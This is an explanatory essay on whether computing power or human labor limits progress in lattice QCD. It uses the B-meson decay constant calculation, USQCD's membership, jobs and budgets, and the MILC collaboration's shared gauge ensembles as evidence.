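# Human labor and collaboration as limits on progress in lattice QCD

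## What a lattice QCD result needs from machines and from people

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, neutrons and many short-lived particles. Gluons carry this force, much as photons carry the electromagnetic force. For weaker forces, physicists start from free particles and add the interaction as a series of ever smaller corrections. This method fails at the energies where quarks bind, because the corrections are not small.

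Lattice QCD replaces continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid. The quark fields sit on the grid points, the gluon field sits on the links between them, and a computer works out the properties of particles from there. Joó, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Status and Future Perspectives for Lattice Gauge Theory Calculations to the Exascale*, a planning paper for the US lattice collaboration USQCD, call it the only known method that needs neither a model of the strong force nor such a series. Formally, the computer estimates an average over every possible arrangement $U$ of the gluon field:

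$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{1}{Z}\int dU\,O[U]\,e^{-S[U]}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}O[U_i]$$

Here $O$ is the quantity of interest, $e^{-S}$ is the weight of each arrangement in QCD, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. Nobody can do the integral on the left, so the program draws a sample of $N$ typical arrangements and averages $O$ over them. Each sampled arrangement is called a gauge configuration, and a set of them with the same lattice spacing, volume and quark masses is called an ensemble.

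The largest lattice in *B- and D-meson leptonic decay constants from four-flavor lattice QCD* (Bazavov, Bernard and colleagues, 2017) had 144 points along each direction of space and 288 in time, or about 860 million points, with four 3×3 complex matrices at each. Getting from one configuration to the next may require solving the Dirac equation (the equation for a quark moving through the gluon field) hundreds of times. Joó and colleagues put the time for a single update on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, at between ten minutes and an hour on hundreds or thousands of graphics processors. The updates have to run one after another because each starts from the last.

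Judging by how a single result is produced, computer time may not be the only thing that sets the pace of lattice QCD, though it is easy to see why people say it is.

### One number from start to finish

The number is the decay constant of the B meson, a particle made of a heavy bottom quark and a light quark (strictly, one of the two is an antiquark). Now and then the pair annihilates through the weak force and leaves, say, a tau lepton and a neutrino. The rate depends on how strongly the weak force couples the two kinds of quark, a constant of nature with the symbol $|V_{ub}|$, and on how readily the pair meets at a point. The decay constant $f_B$ measures the latter:

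$$\langle 0|A_0|B\rangle = M_B f_B$$

where $A_0$ is the axial current, the operator that annihilates the pair, and $M_B$ is the meson's mass. Experiments measure the rate and lattice QCD supplies $f_B$, which leaves $|V_{ub}|$ as the only unknown. Bazavov and colleagues, from the Fermilab Lattice and MILC collaborations, found 189.4 ± 1.4 MeV for the charged B meson, and called their B-meson results three times more precise than the best earlier lattice values.

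Someone first has to choose a lattice action, which is a version of QCD defined on a grid. Many actions agree as the grid spacing goes to zero, but they differ on any real grid, and the naive one produces spurious extra quarks. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedies. Staggered quarks keep the extra copies and correct for them. Wilson quarks make the copies very heavy, but this breaks chiral symmetry, a symmetry between left- and right-handed quarks that is important for pions. Domain-wall quarks restore that symmetry by adding a fictional fifth dimension, which takes more machine time. The Fermilab/MILC team chose HISQ ("highly improved staggered quarks") because its grid errors are small and its axial current needs no conversion factor.

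The machine then generates configurations for ensembles that people have planned. The team used 24 ensembles at six lattice spacings, from about 0.15 down to 0.03 femtometres (a proton is a bit under 2 across). Most had around 1,000 configurations; the largest lattice had 420. In several ensembles, the team deliberately used the wrong strange-quark mass to measure how much it affects the results. In the others, the team estimated the quark masses from short trial runs or neighbouring ensembles. These estimates were always slightly off and needed correcting afterwards.

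On the finest grids something less tidy happened. The topological charge $Q$, a number that characterizes the twisting of the gluon field, changed so slowly that the chain never sampled its values properly. The team did not wait for a longer run. Bernard and Toussaint, two of its members, had already worked out how the decay constant shifts when $Q$ is stuck:

$$f_{Q,V}\approx f+\frac{f''}{2\chi_T V}\left(1-\frac{Q^2}{\chi_T V}\right)$$

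Here $V$ is the space-time volume, $\chi_T$ is the value of $\langle Q^2\rangle/V$ in a well-sampled ensemble, and $f''$ comes from an effective theory of mesons. The team applied the formula to three ensembles and counted the full change in the answer as a possible error. This change was smaller than the statistical errors but not negligible compared with the other errors.

The next step is to compute quark propagators, which describe how a quark gets from one place on the lattice to another. A solver does this by inverting the quark matrix, and the work is almost entirely done by machine. Joó and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million solves per configuration, depending on the quantity. People decide how to allocate the solves. The computation needed grows roughly as one over the quark mass, so Bazavov and colleagues left out the lightest quarks on the 0.03-femtometre ensemble.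 They used coarser lattices to determine the dependence on light-quark mass and the finest one for the approach to zero spacing.

A program then joins the propagators into a correlator, here the ensemble average for a meson created at one time and annihilated $t$ steps later. It joins them according to Wick contractions, which are ways of pairing up the quark fields. A B meson has only one contraction, while small nuclei have up to thousands. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *LQCDMASTER*, rank turning a physics idea into a working script as the hardest step in the workflow. They say experts typically need hours to days per observable, with three to five rounds of debugging. AI agents have recently begun to do some of this work.

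The correlator is not yet a mass or a decay constant. It is a sum over every state with the right quantum numbers:

$$C(t)=\sum_j A_j e^{-M_j t}+(-1)^t\sum_k A'_k e^{-M'_k t}$$

The lightest state in the first sum is the B meson, and its amplitude $A_0$ gives $f_B$. The alternating terms come from using staggered quarks. Heavier states contaminate the signal at short times and noise overwhelms it at long times, so a person has to pick a starting time and a number of states to include. Bazavov and colleagues started at 0.77 femtometres for one type of source and 0.68 for another, and fitted five states. They also set prior estimates for the energy gaps between states, using 700 ± 200 MeV for the first excitation and a much tighter 700 ± 60 MeV for the next, because looser values made the fits unstable. Then they repeated the analysis with three states and later starting times, and used the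 difference to estimate an error.

*LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers a related kind of lattice analysis, distinguishes fairly clearly between steps a script could do and steps that need researchers. Operations such as a Fourier transform are deterministic once someone has fixed the scheme. Fit windows and numbers of states have no universal default, so researchers propose them, look at the diagnostics and revise.

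Renormalization converts the lattice number into one that other physicists can use. With HISQ quarks there is nothing to do here: *The Beauty of Lattice Perturbation Theory* (2012) lists this as an advantage of the action, since it spares people the calculation of conversion factors. Earlier work on $f_B$ had no such luck. Na, Monahan and colleagues (2012), in *The B and $B_s$ Meson Decay Constants from Lattice QCD*, members of the HPQCD collaboration, used a non-relativistic approximation for the bottom quark (NRQCD), which works on fairly coarse grids. But the current in the approximate theory is not the current of real QCD, and the two need matching:

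$$\langle A_0\rangle=(1+\alpha_s\rho_0)\langle J^{(0)}\rangle+\dots$$

$J^{(0)}$ is the main lattice current, $\alpha_s$ is the strength of the strong force at the scale of the grid, and $\rho_0$ is a matching factor that theorists calculate from Feynman diagrams on the lattice. They had calculated the term in $\alpha_s$, but nobody had calculated the term in $\alpha_s^2$.

The next step is to extrapolate to zero lattice spacing, where the physics lies in choosing the formula for the fit. Bazavov and colleagues fit the data from all their spacings and quark masses at once, using a formula that combines an effective theory for heavy quarks, one for light quarks and one for the errors the grid introduces.

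Checks take up much of the rest. *Decay constants $f_B$ and $f_{B_s}$ and quark masses $m_b$ and $m_c$* (2016) describes the routine for an earlier HISQ analysis. Researchers repeat the analysis with other fit functions, with and without the coarsest grids, and with other inputs for the scale. They then discard the bad fits and take the extremes of the remaining results as the systematic error. Na and colleagues tried eight variations on their extrapolation, and each changed $f_B$ by less than 1 MeV. A second calculation with a different action is a stronger check than any of these because it is unlikely to contain the same mistakes. For the $B_s$ meson, which has a strange quark in place of the light one, NRQCD gave $f_{B_s}$ = 0.228 ± 0.010 GeV and HISQ gave 0.225 ± 0.004 GeV.

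### The case for computer time as the only limit

The simplest argument that computing limits lattice QCD is that the statistical error of an average over $N$ independent configurations falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so generating more configurations reduces it. Joó and colleagues write that "given sufficient computer time high-precision calculations are possible". They say that the size of computer allocations limits progress on propagators, and doubt that any single exascale machine, which performs $10^{18}$ operations per second, could meet the full need. Boyle and colleagues estimate that a small lattice of $32^3\times64$ points needs 1.5 exaflop-hours, where an exaflop-hour is one hour at that speed. The lattice they would like for B mesons needs 12,000, or 500 days of an exascale machine running at full speed on nothing else.

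A stronger version of the argument is that enough machines would make most of the judgment described in the last few pages unnecessary, because nearly all of it compensates for too little computing. Researchers corrected for a frozen topological charge because the chain was too short, and they supplied the energy gaps between states because the data were too noisy to determine them. The extrapolation is long because the grid is coarse, and the matching factor is needed because the grid is too coarse for a relativistic bottom quark.

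For a quantity with an established method, this seems close to right, but how much computing is enough depends on the algorithms. With present ones, both the solver and the sampling slow down as the grid gets finer, so brute force needs more and more computing time. Boyle and colleagues estimate that over almost 40 years, better algorithms gave the field a yearly gain broadly similar to that of Moore's law (the steady improvement in chips), in addition to the gain from the chips themselves. People had to develop those algorithms, so about half of the speed-up came from research labor rather than hardware.

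### Three tests

The binding constraint on a lattice QCD result is the input that, if increased slightly, would have brought the result soonest. Three tests give evidence of which input that was.

1. The same-ensembles test: did a result improve while the ensembles stayed the same? If it did, a shortage of configurations was not what had held it back.
2. The error-budget test: which part of the error shrinks with more configurations? An error budget is a table that splits a result's uncertainty by source.
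3. The queue test: did researchers ask for more machine time than there was, or did some of it sit idle?

The $f_B$ budget of Na and colleagues illustrates the error-budget test. The middle column gives their figures, and the right-hand column adjusts them for ten times as many configurations, which cuts the statistical error by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ and leaves the other errors unchanged. Independent errors add as squares, so the largest one contributes disproportionately to the total.

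| Source of error in $f_B$ | As published (%) | Ten times the configurations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Lattice scale | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Lattice spacing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Relativistic corrections | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Operator matching | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| All others | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.6 | 4.5 |

In 2012, missing theory was the main limit on precision on those lattices. Ten times the machine time would reduce the total error by only a tenth of a percentage point. This calculation slightly understates the benefit, since better data would also reduce the errors from the scale and the extrapolations. But even if those errors shrank by the same factor of 3.2, the total would still be 4.3%. Halving the matching error alone would bring it to about 3.0%, and Na and colleagues put the total without any matching error at 2.1%.

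In the same paper, they reduced the error on $f_B$ to 2.1% by using the ratio of the two decay constants, $f_{B_s}/f_B$, in which the matching error nearly cancels. McNeile, Davies and colleagues (2011), in *High-Precision $f_{B_s}$ and HQET from Relativistic Lattice QCD*, had just computed $f_{B_s}$ with HISQ bottom quarks, which need no matching. Dividing that value by the ratio gave $f_B$ = 0.189 ± 0.004 GeV. Both calculations used configurations that the MILC collaboration had made, so the same-ensembles test also suggests that the improvement came from the method rather than the configurations, although the HISQ calculation needed new solver runs on very fine grids.

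In *B-meson decay constants from improved lattice NRQCD*, Dowdall, Davies and colleagues (2013) later reduced the matching error from 4.1% to 1.4%, still without the $\alpha_s^2$ term. They had an improved action and newer ensembles. They also regrouped the terms of the matching formula, saw that the net first-order correction was tiny, and allowed the unknown coefficient a range of ±0.2, where Na and colleagues had allowed ±0.4. This was reasonable, since the new range was still ten times the first-order coefficient. But it means that a large entry in an error budget can be partly a physicist's opinion about a number nobody has calculated, so the error-budget test is only as reliable as those opinions.

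The limiting factor can also change. Bazavov and colleagues point out that once matching was no longer an issue in the HISQ calculation of $f_{B_s}$, statistics became the largest error, because the finest ensemble had only about 200 configurations. Further progress then needed more machine time. They used it for finer grids and more configurations, and determined $f_{B_s}$ to 0.6%.

### When the tests disagree

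The tests can give different answers for the same project, mostly because they measure different things. An error budget exists only for a completed calculation. If no one has worked out how to compute a quantity, there is no error budget to inspect and no job in the queue, so the missing method does not show up in either.

The queue test is also weak because researchers who pay nothing for machine hours will nearly always ask for more. A full queue therefore shows that extra computing has some value, but gives little evidence of whether an extra physicist would have been more valuable. Idle time is ambiguous too. Boyle and colleagues say that moving lattice code to a new type of machine takes several years, so a new computer could be half-used for lack of programmers while the old one has a waiting list.

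Whether compute or people produced the 2017 result has no good answer, because each made the other more useful. HISQ works well only while the quark mass in grid units, $am$, stays below about 0.8. The bottom quark is about 4.5 times as heavy as the charm quark, so the charm masses that Bazavov and colleagues list imply a bottom-quark $am$ of roughly 1.9 on a 0.09-femtometre grid, 0.8 at 0.042 and 0.6 at 0.03. The years of theory that went into HISQ therefore didn't help with a direct bottom-quark calculation until somebody had enough computing power for the finest grids. In 2012 Na and colleagues expected the HISQ version of $f_B$ to be computationally demanding and some time away, and it took about five years. Very fine grids would also have been much less useful without the HISQ action, because NRQCD calculations cannot simply let the spacing go to zero.

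That is not always true. In the correction for frozen topological charge, for example, theory replaced machine time. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, and it probably differs a good deal from one stage of the work to the next.

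## The United States lattice community: its people, jobs and computer budget

The best-documented lattice workforce is that of USQCD, the collaboration behind the planning paper by Joó and colleagues. Nearly all lattice theorists in the United States belong to it, according to *Overview and USQCD Collaboration Management*, a talk for a government review (Mackenzie, 2012). USQCD obtains computers and software for its members, who do their physics in separate groups of about 5 to 15 people.

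The USQCD collaboration grew out of a shortage of computers. *USQCD* (Edwards 2025), a talk on the collaboration's history, describes the situation around 1990 as "Not enough computing resources!" Commercial supercomputers were expensive, and the machines that lattice groups already had were much too small. During the field's 1990 conference in Tallahassee, several physicists met at a restaurant and set up the QCD Teraflop Project (a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second). Over the following years they made three proposals based on commercial hardware but found no backer for any of them. Groups at Columbia, Brookhaven and Florida State then built a computer out of Texas Instruments signal-processing chips. By 1998 it was running at three sites, and it won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in supercomputing. The shortage of machines therefore also took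 up physicists' time, since those who could not buy a computer designed one.

Edwards says USQCD was founded in 2000 in response to Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer project that alarmed the US. *Computational Nuclear Physics* (Burrows, Carlson and colleagues, 2014) gives the year as 1999. The Department of Energy (DOE) had asked lattice theorists to organize themselves, and in 2001 it also began paying for their software.

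### How members get machine time

The Executive Committee leads USQCD, writes its proposals for hardware and software funding, and appoints the other committees. The Scientific Program Committee, which had seven members in 2012, recommends who gets how much computer time.

According to Mackenzie, the program committee issues a call for proposals each year, and groups apply for one of three kinds of allocation. Type A is for large projects, which in 2011 meant more than 2.5 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour). These projects have to benefit the whole collaboration, either by producing data such as gauge configurations for general use or by computing something on USQCD's list of strategic goals. Type B projects are smaller and do not have this requirement; the committee aims to give them 10–15% of the total. Type C covers exploratory work such as testing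 code, up to 100,000 core-hours. The committee reviews the proposals and then calls an all-hands meeting, where applicants present their plans and the other members discuss them. About 57 members came in 2012. More recently, groups have submitted about 30 proposals a year.

Members get computing hours free in return for writing proposals, giving talks and serving on committees, so they never have to choose between spending money on a million core-hours and on half a year of a postdoctoral researcher. Boroski (2012), in *LQCD-ext Project Management*, reports complaints from some users that applicants could not see why the committee preferred some proposals to others.

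### Members and jobs

USQCD had about 90 members in 2000 and about 145 in 2012, and Edwards counted 192 in July 2025, which is growth of about 3% a year. Its computing resources grew much faster. Blum, Van de Water and colleagues (2013) wrote *Lattice field theory for the energy and intensity frontiers* for Snowmass, the exercise in which US particle physicists set out their needs for the coming decade. They say USQCD's computing resources had for some time doubled about every year and a half. If that rate had held from 2000 to 2012, those resources would have grown by a factor of 256 while the membership grew by a factor of 1.6.

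Most of those machines did not stand idle, so one physicist can evidently use much more computer time when it is available, for example by running much the same program on a finer grid. This supports the view that computer time is the limit. But at that rate, each member had about 160 times as much computer time to plan for in 2012 as in 2000, and a shortage of people could have grown unnoticed during those years.

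Nearly half of the members counted in Mackenzie's 2012 membership survey were students or postdocs. The survey lists 46 university faculty, 25 research scientists, 34 postdoctoral researchers, 37 graduate students and 4 others. Burrows and colleagues write that junior researchers, including tenure-track faculty, had carried much of the burden of the calculations in computational nuclear physics.

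What happened to these people afterwards? Edwards (2022), in *Report from the Executive Committee*, counts the faculty and staff jobs that lattice physicists had taken since 2003:

| Type of job | Number |
|---|---|
| US research institution, nuclear physics | 23 |
| US research institution, particle physics | 13 |
| Computational scientist | 7 |
| Teaching college | 3 |
| Industry | 6 |
| Abroad | 17 |
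| Total | 69 |

The first two rows leave out five and two more, respectively, which he lists separately without explanation. The total is about four jobs a year, a quarter of them outside the United States. He also reports ten new US faculty jobs in the preceding four years. A year later, *Report from the Executive Committee* (Edwards, 2023) gave the figure as more than ten in five years, so hiring had probably not sped up.

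More than 130 graduate students finished their doctorates between 2003 and 2025, about six a year, and others came from abroad. Mackenzie found in 2012 that the United States gained people at the student and postdoctoral level and lost them at the junior-faculty level. These counts do not match person by person, because some graduates never wanted a lattice job and some jobs went to people trained elsewhere, but they suggest that the field lacked posts rather than applicants. If so, money could have relieved a shortage of labor almost as directly as a shortage of machines, although a faculty post is a commitment of decades, compared with a few years for a computer cluster.

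Of the lattice theorists who found jobs in the decade up to 2012, 7 of 11 in nuclear physics went to research institutions, compared with 5 of 16 in particle physics. The later table shows the same tendency. One likely reason is the joint post, in which a national laboratory and a university share an appointment. Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, offered several of these, and Edwards identifies them as the main driver of job creation. The numbers are small and nuclear physics may have been hiring for other reasons, but one would expect this pattern if good applicants were plentiful and posts were scarce.

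In his July 2025 talk, Edwards said job creation had been good over the years but was "very much threatened". He gave no reason on the slide.

### What the money bought

Boroski sets out the original budget of LQCD-ext, the DOE project that supplied USQCD with its own computers in the fiscal years 2010 to 2014:

| Item | Million dollars | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and storage | 10.405 | 57 |
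| Personnel | 6.885 | 38 |
| Spare parts, tape and other supplies | 0.440 | 2 |
| Reserve | 0.360 | 2 |
| Travel | 0.060 | 0.3 |
| Total | 18.150 | 100 |

The $6.9 million for personnel paid the people who bought, installed and ran the machines at Brookhaven, Fermilab and Jefferson Lab. They did not do the physics, and the project's scope expressly excluded software development. Their salaries are therefore part of the cost of computer time, and a comparison of machine costs with research labor costs should count the whole $18.15 million as machine costs.

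Other grants paid for the programming. In 2011–12 USQCD had about $1.8 million from SciDAC, a DOE program for scientific computing, which Mackenzie says went into shared libraries, new algorithms and adapting code to new machines. LQCD-ext had budgeted $1.97 million for equipment in fiscal 2012, so the DOE was spending nearly as much on lattice software as on new USQCD computers. In *CompF2*, a report from the next Snowmass exercise, Boyle, Pedro and Qiang (2022) say that SciDAC and the Exascale Computing Project paid for senior staff, postdocs and graduate students. This support went up and down. In 2014 Burrows and colleagues wrote that lattice QCD for nuclear physics needed at least as much support as the second round of SciDAC had provided, and that this would require a significant increase over the third round.

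The physicists depended on university salaries, laboratory budgets and theory grants from the DOE and the National Science Foundation. Blum and colleagues name these grants as the way to support postdocs and junior faculty, but give no sums. The 2012 survey listed 96 students, postdocs and research scientists. If each cost $100,000 a year, which is a round guess, they would have cost $9.6 million in total, about five times that year's equipment budget, before counting any professors.

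That does not mean people cost more than computing overall, because USQCD's own machines supplied only a third to a half of the total computing, according to Edwards in 2023. The rest came from leadership-class computers, the very large machines at national laboratories, which are free to users. Edwards puts the DOE's investment in those facilities at $2 billion, but they also serve many other sciences, and there is no obvious way to work out the lattice share.

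The budget for USQCD's own machines has barely changed in more than a decade. *Report from the Executive Committee* (Edwards, 2024) lists $2.5 million a year from the DOE's particle physics office, $1 million from its nuclear physics office, and another $0.3 million for storage. LQCD-ext had planned on $3.6 million for 2012, when USQCD had about a quarter fewer members and a dollar bought more. For 2025–2029, USQCD asked for $4.5 million a year.

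### Evidence that machine time was scarce

Mackenzie reproduces the program committee's table of requests for 2012/13. Members asked for 489 million hours on ordinary clusters, about 1.9 times the 259 million core-hours a year that USQCD's machines could then supply. They also asked for 7.4 million hours on graphics processors. The clusters had 632 of these, which would have supplied about 5.1 million hours if each ran for 8,000 hours a year.

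The factor of 1.9 probably overstates the shortage, because new machines were on the way. Blum and colleagues put the capacity of the conventional clusters at 570 million core-hours a year as of July 2013. That would have covered all of the previous year's request, though members were presumably asking for more by then. Mackenzie does not give the unit of the requests, but core-hours on a standard Fermilab cluster seem likely.

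The computer time people used is better evidence of demand than the time they requested. In 2012 USQCD had an allocation of 50 million core-hours at Argonne and used 143 million. At Oak Ridge it had 46 million and used 78 million. Much of the extra time at Argonne came from low-priority queues, which let projects run on processors that would otherwise be idle. USQCD had used even more there in 2010, 187 million core-hours, but its use fell once other scientists wanted more of the machine. USQCD also kept three of its own computers running past their planned retirement. This is partly why the project's machines delivered 43% more computing in fiscal 2011 than it had promised, a figure Boroski reported.

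What happened in 2008 comes closest to showing what extra computer time was worth. Argonne had a new IBM computer, a Blue Gene/P, and according to Mackenzie, USQCD was the only project with a multi-year program ready to run on it from the start. USQCD used about a third of the machine's time that year and completed three years' worth of configuration generation. Machine time was clearly the limit on producing those ensembles, because having more of it produced them about two years sooner. But USQCD could use the extra time only because people had already prepared the code. Other projects could have had some of the same hours but were slower to use them, presumably because they hadn't prepared in the same way.

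The most explicit claim that computing power limits progress concerns the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An experiment at Fermilab very precisely measures a small excess in the strength of the muon's magnetism, described by a quantity called $g-2$. Comparing the measurement with theory requires a contribution from quarks that lattice QCD can compute. In May 2021 a DOE review panel recommended that USQCD prioritize this calculation and seek a decisive prediction before the experiment's next result. According to Edwards's 2022 report, USQCD agreed with the spirit of the recommendation but said that such a pace was impossible without sufficient resources, meaning time on leadership-class computers such as Frontier and Aurora.

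Eight years before that review, Blum and colleagues had described the problem differently. They expected faster computers to keep reducing the errors in well-established quantities. They put muon $g-2$ in another group, where the calculations needed more computing but physicists were also still developing the methods. If both accounts are right, the limit shifted from methods towards computing power over those eight years. The reply may also have focused on computers because the panel was reviewing a computing program.

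### Evidence that people were scarce

Lattice physicists also asked for support for people when they wrote for a wider audience. In 2013 Blum and colleagues asked for continued support for postdocs and junior faculty. They also wanted positions for the postdocs and staff who write lattice code, because theory grants alone could not support them. In 2014 Burrows and colleagues called for new investment, rising to about $10 million a year, in people, software and mid-sized computers across computational nuclear theory. They argued that nuclear physics computing had improved far more since 2007 than faster hardware could explain, and credited better algorithms and code.

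Boyle, Pedro and Qiang make the fullest case about careers. Lattice QCD depends on specialized software that takes considerable expertise to write and maintain, and they want the laboratories to create career paths that would keep the best of these experts. Theoretical particle physics, they say, was among the last areas of physics to recognize the importance of computation in forefront research. University hiring committees may therefore value a young physicist's years of work on algorithms less than years spent on equations. They propose a larger permanent software staff at the laboratories and five-year tenure-track posts that the DOE would fund jointly with universities, on the Jefferson Lab model. A new professor also brings in doctoral students and builds a research group, so one such post could add several people to the field.

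This account of how a field could train plenty of skilled people and still run short of them is plausible, but it is much less precise than the case for machines. The same authors ask for computers at least ten times faster than the planned exascale systems and support this with a table of lattice sizes and the computing they require, but they give no number of posts in their recommendations. Blum and colleagues give none in their summary either, although they tabulate the computing they planned on for each year from 2015 to 2019, a sixfold increase. The numbers may be missing partly because a project nobody had time to start leaves no rejected request to count.

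Nearly all of this evidence, on both sides, comes from people who were asking for money, often the same people. Mackenzie, who presented the hardware project in 2012, is an author of the 2013 report. Edwards, who presented the reply on muon $g-2$, is an author of the 2014 one, and Boyle leads one of the current software grants. They wanted both machines and posts, and asked each funder for what it could give. Their requests therefore show that more of either would have been useful, but not which the field needed more.

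Trades between computing and labor are more informative, because people had to give up some of one to get more of the other. Halfway through LQCD-ext, Boroski and his colleagues took $359,000 out of the budget for computers and put $171,000 more into storage and $153,000 more into staff, partly because they were about to take on additional machines and needed people to operate them. They also planned a trade in the other direction, paying for some of the staff and supplies for a new Blue Gene/Q at Brookhaven in exchange for a tenth of one rack. For small projects, Boyle, Pedro and Qiang recommend keeping ordinary processor clusters available, because rewriting the code for faster hardware would take more human effort than it was worth. The first two cases involve small sums and mostly the labor of machine operators, while the third is about research labor.

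## MILC and its partners: generating ensembles once and sharing them

In 1980 Michael Creutz, a physicist at Brookhaven, published one of the first computer simulations of a lattice gauge theory as its sole author. One person could manage the whole job because his grid had at most ten points along each side and his theory had no quarks and only two colors of charge (QCD has three). By contrast, *High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment* (Davies, Follana and colleagues, 2003) has 26 authors at 14 institutions.

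Much of the difference comes from sea quarks, the quark-antiquark pairs that constantly appear and vanish in the vacuum. Simulating them takes far more computing time than any other part of the calculation, and for years most groups either left them out or made them 10 to 20 times too heavy. Generating ensembles with realistic sea quarks takes whole collaborations several years, according to *Lattice gauge ensembles and data management* (2025), which covers 16 collaborations.

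How much does it help to share the product? Suppose that a set of ensembles takes $G$ machine hours to generate, and that each physics project then takes another $M$ hours to compute its propagators. If $n$ projects use the same ensembles instead of each making its own, the total computing falls by a factor of

$$\frac{n(G+M)}{G+nM}$$

When $G$ and $M$ are equal, this factor is 1.8 for ten projects and cannot exceed $1+G/M = 2$. Sharing therefore saves a useful but limited amount of machine time. It can save much more labor, because a group of two or three people may not realistically be able to run a campaign of several years.

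### The MILC ensembles

MILC (the name stands for MIMD Lattice Computation, after a type of parallel computer) is a collaboration based mainly at American universities. Its own account of its work is *Full nonperturbative QCD simulations with 2+1 flavors of improved staggered quarks* (Bazavov, Toussaint and colleagues, 2009), which *Reviews of Modern Physics* published in 2010. It covers ten years with a single lattice action, a version of staggered quarks called asqtad that came before HISQ. Adding up the ensembles it lists as of December 2008 gives these totals:

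| Approximate spacing (femtometres) | Ensembles | Configurations | Largest lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 4 | 1,484 | $16^3\times48$ |
| 0.15 | 5 | 3,091 | $20^3\times48$ |
| 0.12 | 15 | 11,896 | $32^3\times64$ |
| 0.09 | 11 | 10,125 | $64^3\times96$ |
| 0.06 | 6 | 4,122 | $64^3\times144$ |
| 0.045 | 1 | 861 | $64^3\times192$ |
| Total | 42 | 31,579 | |

All but two of the 42 ensembles include up, down and strange sea quarks. MILC began with a lattice spacing of 0.12 femtometres. As computers improved, it reduced the spacing by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ at a time, so that each step halved the main grid error. It added coarser lattices later, partly to study hot matter and partly to improve the extrapolation to zero spacing. Simulating up and down quarks at their real, very light masses would have taken too much computing time, so MILC used a range of heavier masses and extrapolated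 to the real ones.

MILC had to choose the strange-quark mass before each run, but could determine the correct value only by analyzing the finished ensembles. Its first estimates were wrong by as much as 25%. Every later user had to correct for the error, which still took far fewer resources than generating the ensembles again.

MILC released all of these ensembles to the public. *Partially Quenched Chiral Perturbation Theory and a Massless Up Quark* describes a study that began too early to benefit. No good ensembles with three sea quarks were available at the start, so the project used its limited computers to generate small ensembles with an unimproved action. By the end, ten MILC ensembles were available, and the same analysis on those would have given smaller errors and two more constants of the effective theory of mesons. The author expected such sharing to greatly increase the number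 of people who could do significant research.

### The joint paper of 2004

Sharing the ensembles would help only if they were correct, and three other collaborations, HPQCD, UKQCD and Fermilab Lattice, joined MILC to test this. *2+1 flavor simulations of QCD with improved staggered quarks* (Heller, 2006) describes their purpose as validating the simulations. Their work led to the 26-author paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2003 and in a journal in 2004.

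MILC supplied the gluon configurations and the raw data for pions and kaons, and HPQCD supplied the heavy-quark propagators. The bottom quarks used NRQCD, the non-relativistic method from the $f_B$ example, and the charm quarks used an action that three of the Fermilab Lattice authors had published in 1997. The team's perturbation theory built on earlier work by Davies and others. Probably none of these groups could have supplied all of this alone in 2003.

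The simulation had five adjustable numbers: one mass for both the up and down quarks, the masses of the strange, charm and bottom quarks, and the strength of the strong force. The team fixed all five using five measured quantities. Four were essentially the masses of the pion, the kaon, the $D_s$ meson and the upsilon ($\Upsilon$, a bottom quark bound to its antiquark). The fifth was the mass difference between the upsilon and its first excited state, which set the lattice spacing.

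The authors then computed nine other quantities, all of a kind they called "gold-plated". Experiments had measured these quantities to better than 1%, and they involve only stable or very narrow particles, with at most one before and one after any decay. The nine were the decay constants of the pion and kaon, a combination of baryon masses, the difference between twice the $B_s$ mass and the upsilon mass, and five mass differences among charm-anticharm and bottom-antibottom states.

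Without sea quarks, the results differed from experiment by as much as 10–15%, and tuning with different quantities could raise this to 20–30%. With sea quarks, all nine results agreed with experiment within errors of 3% or less.

They also calculated the strength of the strong force from the simulations, setting the lattice spacing in two ways. The two results differed by ten standard deviations without sea quarks but agreed to within 1% with realistic ones. They found a value of 0.121 ± 0.003 at the mass of the Z boson, the standard reference energy, compared with a world average of 0.117 ± 0.002.

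This was strong evidence, but the authors chose the nine quantities, and six of the nine results came from a single lattice spacing. *The Physics of Charm*, a review of experimental results, also points out that the measurements already existed when the team did the calculations. Predictions are a harder test, and Davies and colleagues themselves suggested predicting the decay rates of $D$ and $D_s$ mesons before the CLEO-c experiment measured them. In the later MILC review, Bazavov and colleagues reported that experiments had confirmed a few such predictions.

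Davies and colleagues say this became possible in 2003 mostly because of the improved staggered action, which they say was 50 to 1,000 times more efficient than alternatives of comparable accuracy. At the rate USQCD's computing resources were growing, even a 50-fold gain from hardware would have taken more than eight years. Several of them had developed the action, so their estimate may be generous. Still, a few people working on theory in the late 1990s apparently saved the field most of a decade of waiting for better computers.

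### What other groups did with the ensembles

By 2009, more than 85 physicists outside MILC, at nearly 40 institutions, had used its configurations in research on topics including quark masses, pion scattering and the structure of the proton. The joint paper lists 11 authors under MILC's name, so there were roughly eight outside users for every member.

Some of these groups were tiny. Two people, Christopher Aubin and Tom Blum, used three of the 0.09-femtometre ensembles to estimate the leading contribution of quarks to the muon's $g-2$. Depending on how they extrapolated to the real quark masses, they got 721 ± 15 or 748 ± 21, in units of $10^{-10}$, with only statistical errors included. An estimate based on electron-positron collisions gave 692.1 ± 5.6. Bazavov and colleagues say that the lattice result was not yet competitive, but it was a serious attempt at a quantity that a US review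 panel would treat as urgent 14 years later.

Sharing also let groups check each other's analysis. HPQCD calculated the strength of the strong force from 22 short-distance quantities measured on MILC lattices, using third-order perturbation theory, and got 0.1183 ± 0.0008. This was nearly four times as precise as the 2003 value, which was based on second-order theory. Another group then reanalyzed three of the 22 quantities with different choices and got 0.1192 ± 0.0011. The two results agree, but the comparison tests only the analysis because both groups used lattice data from the same source.

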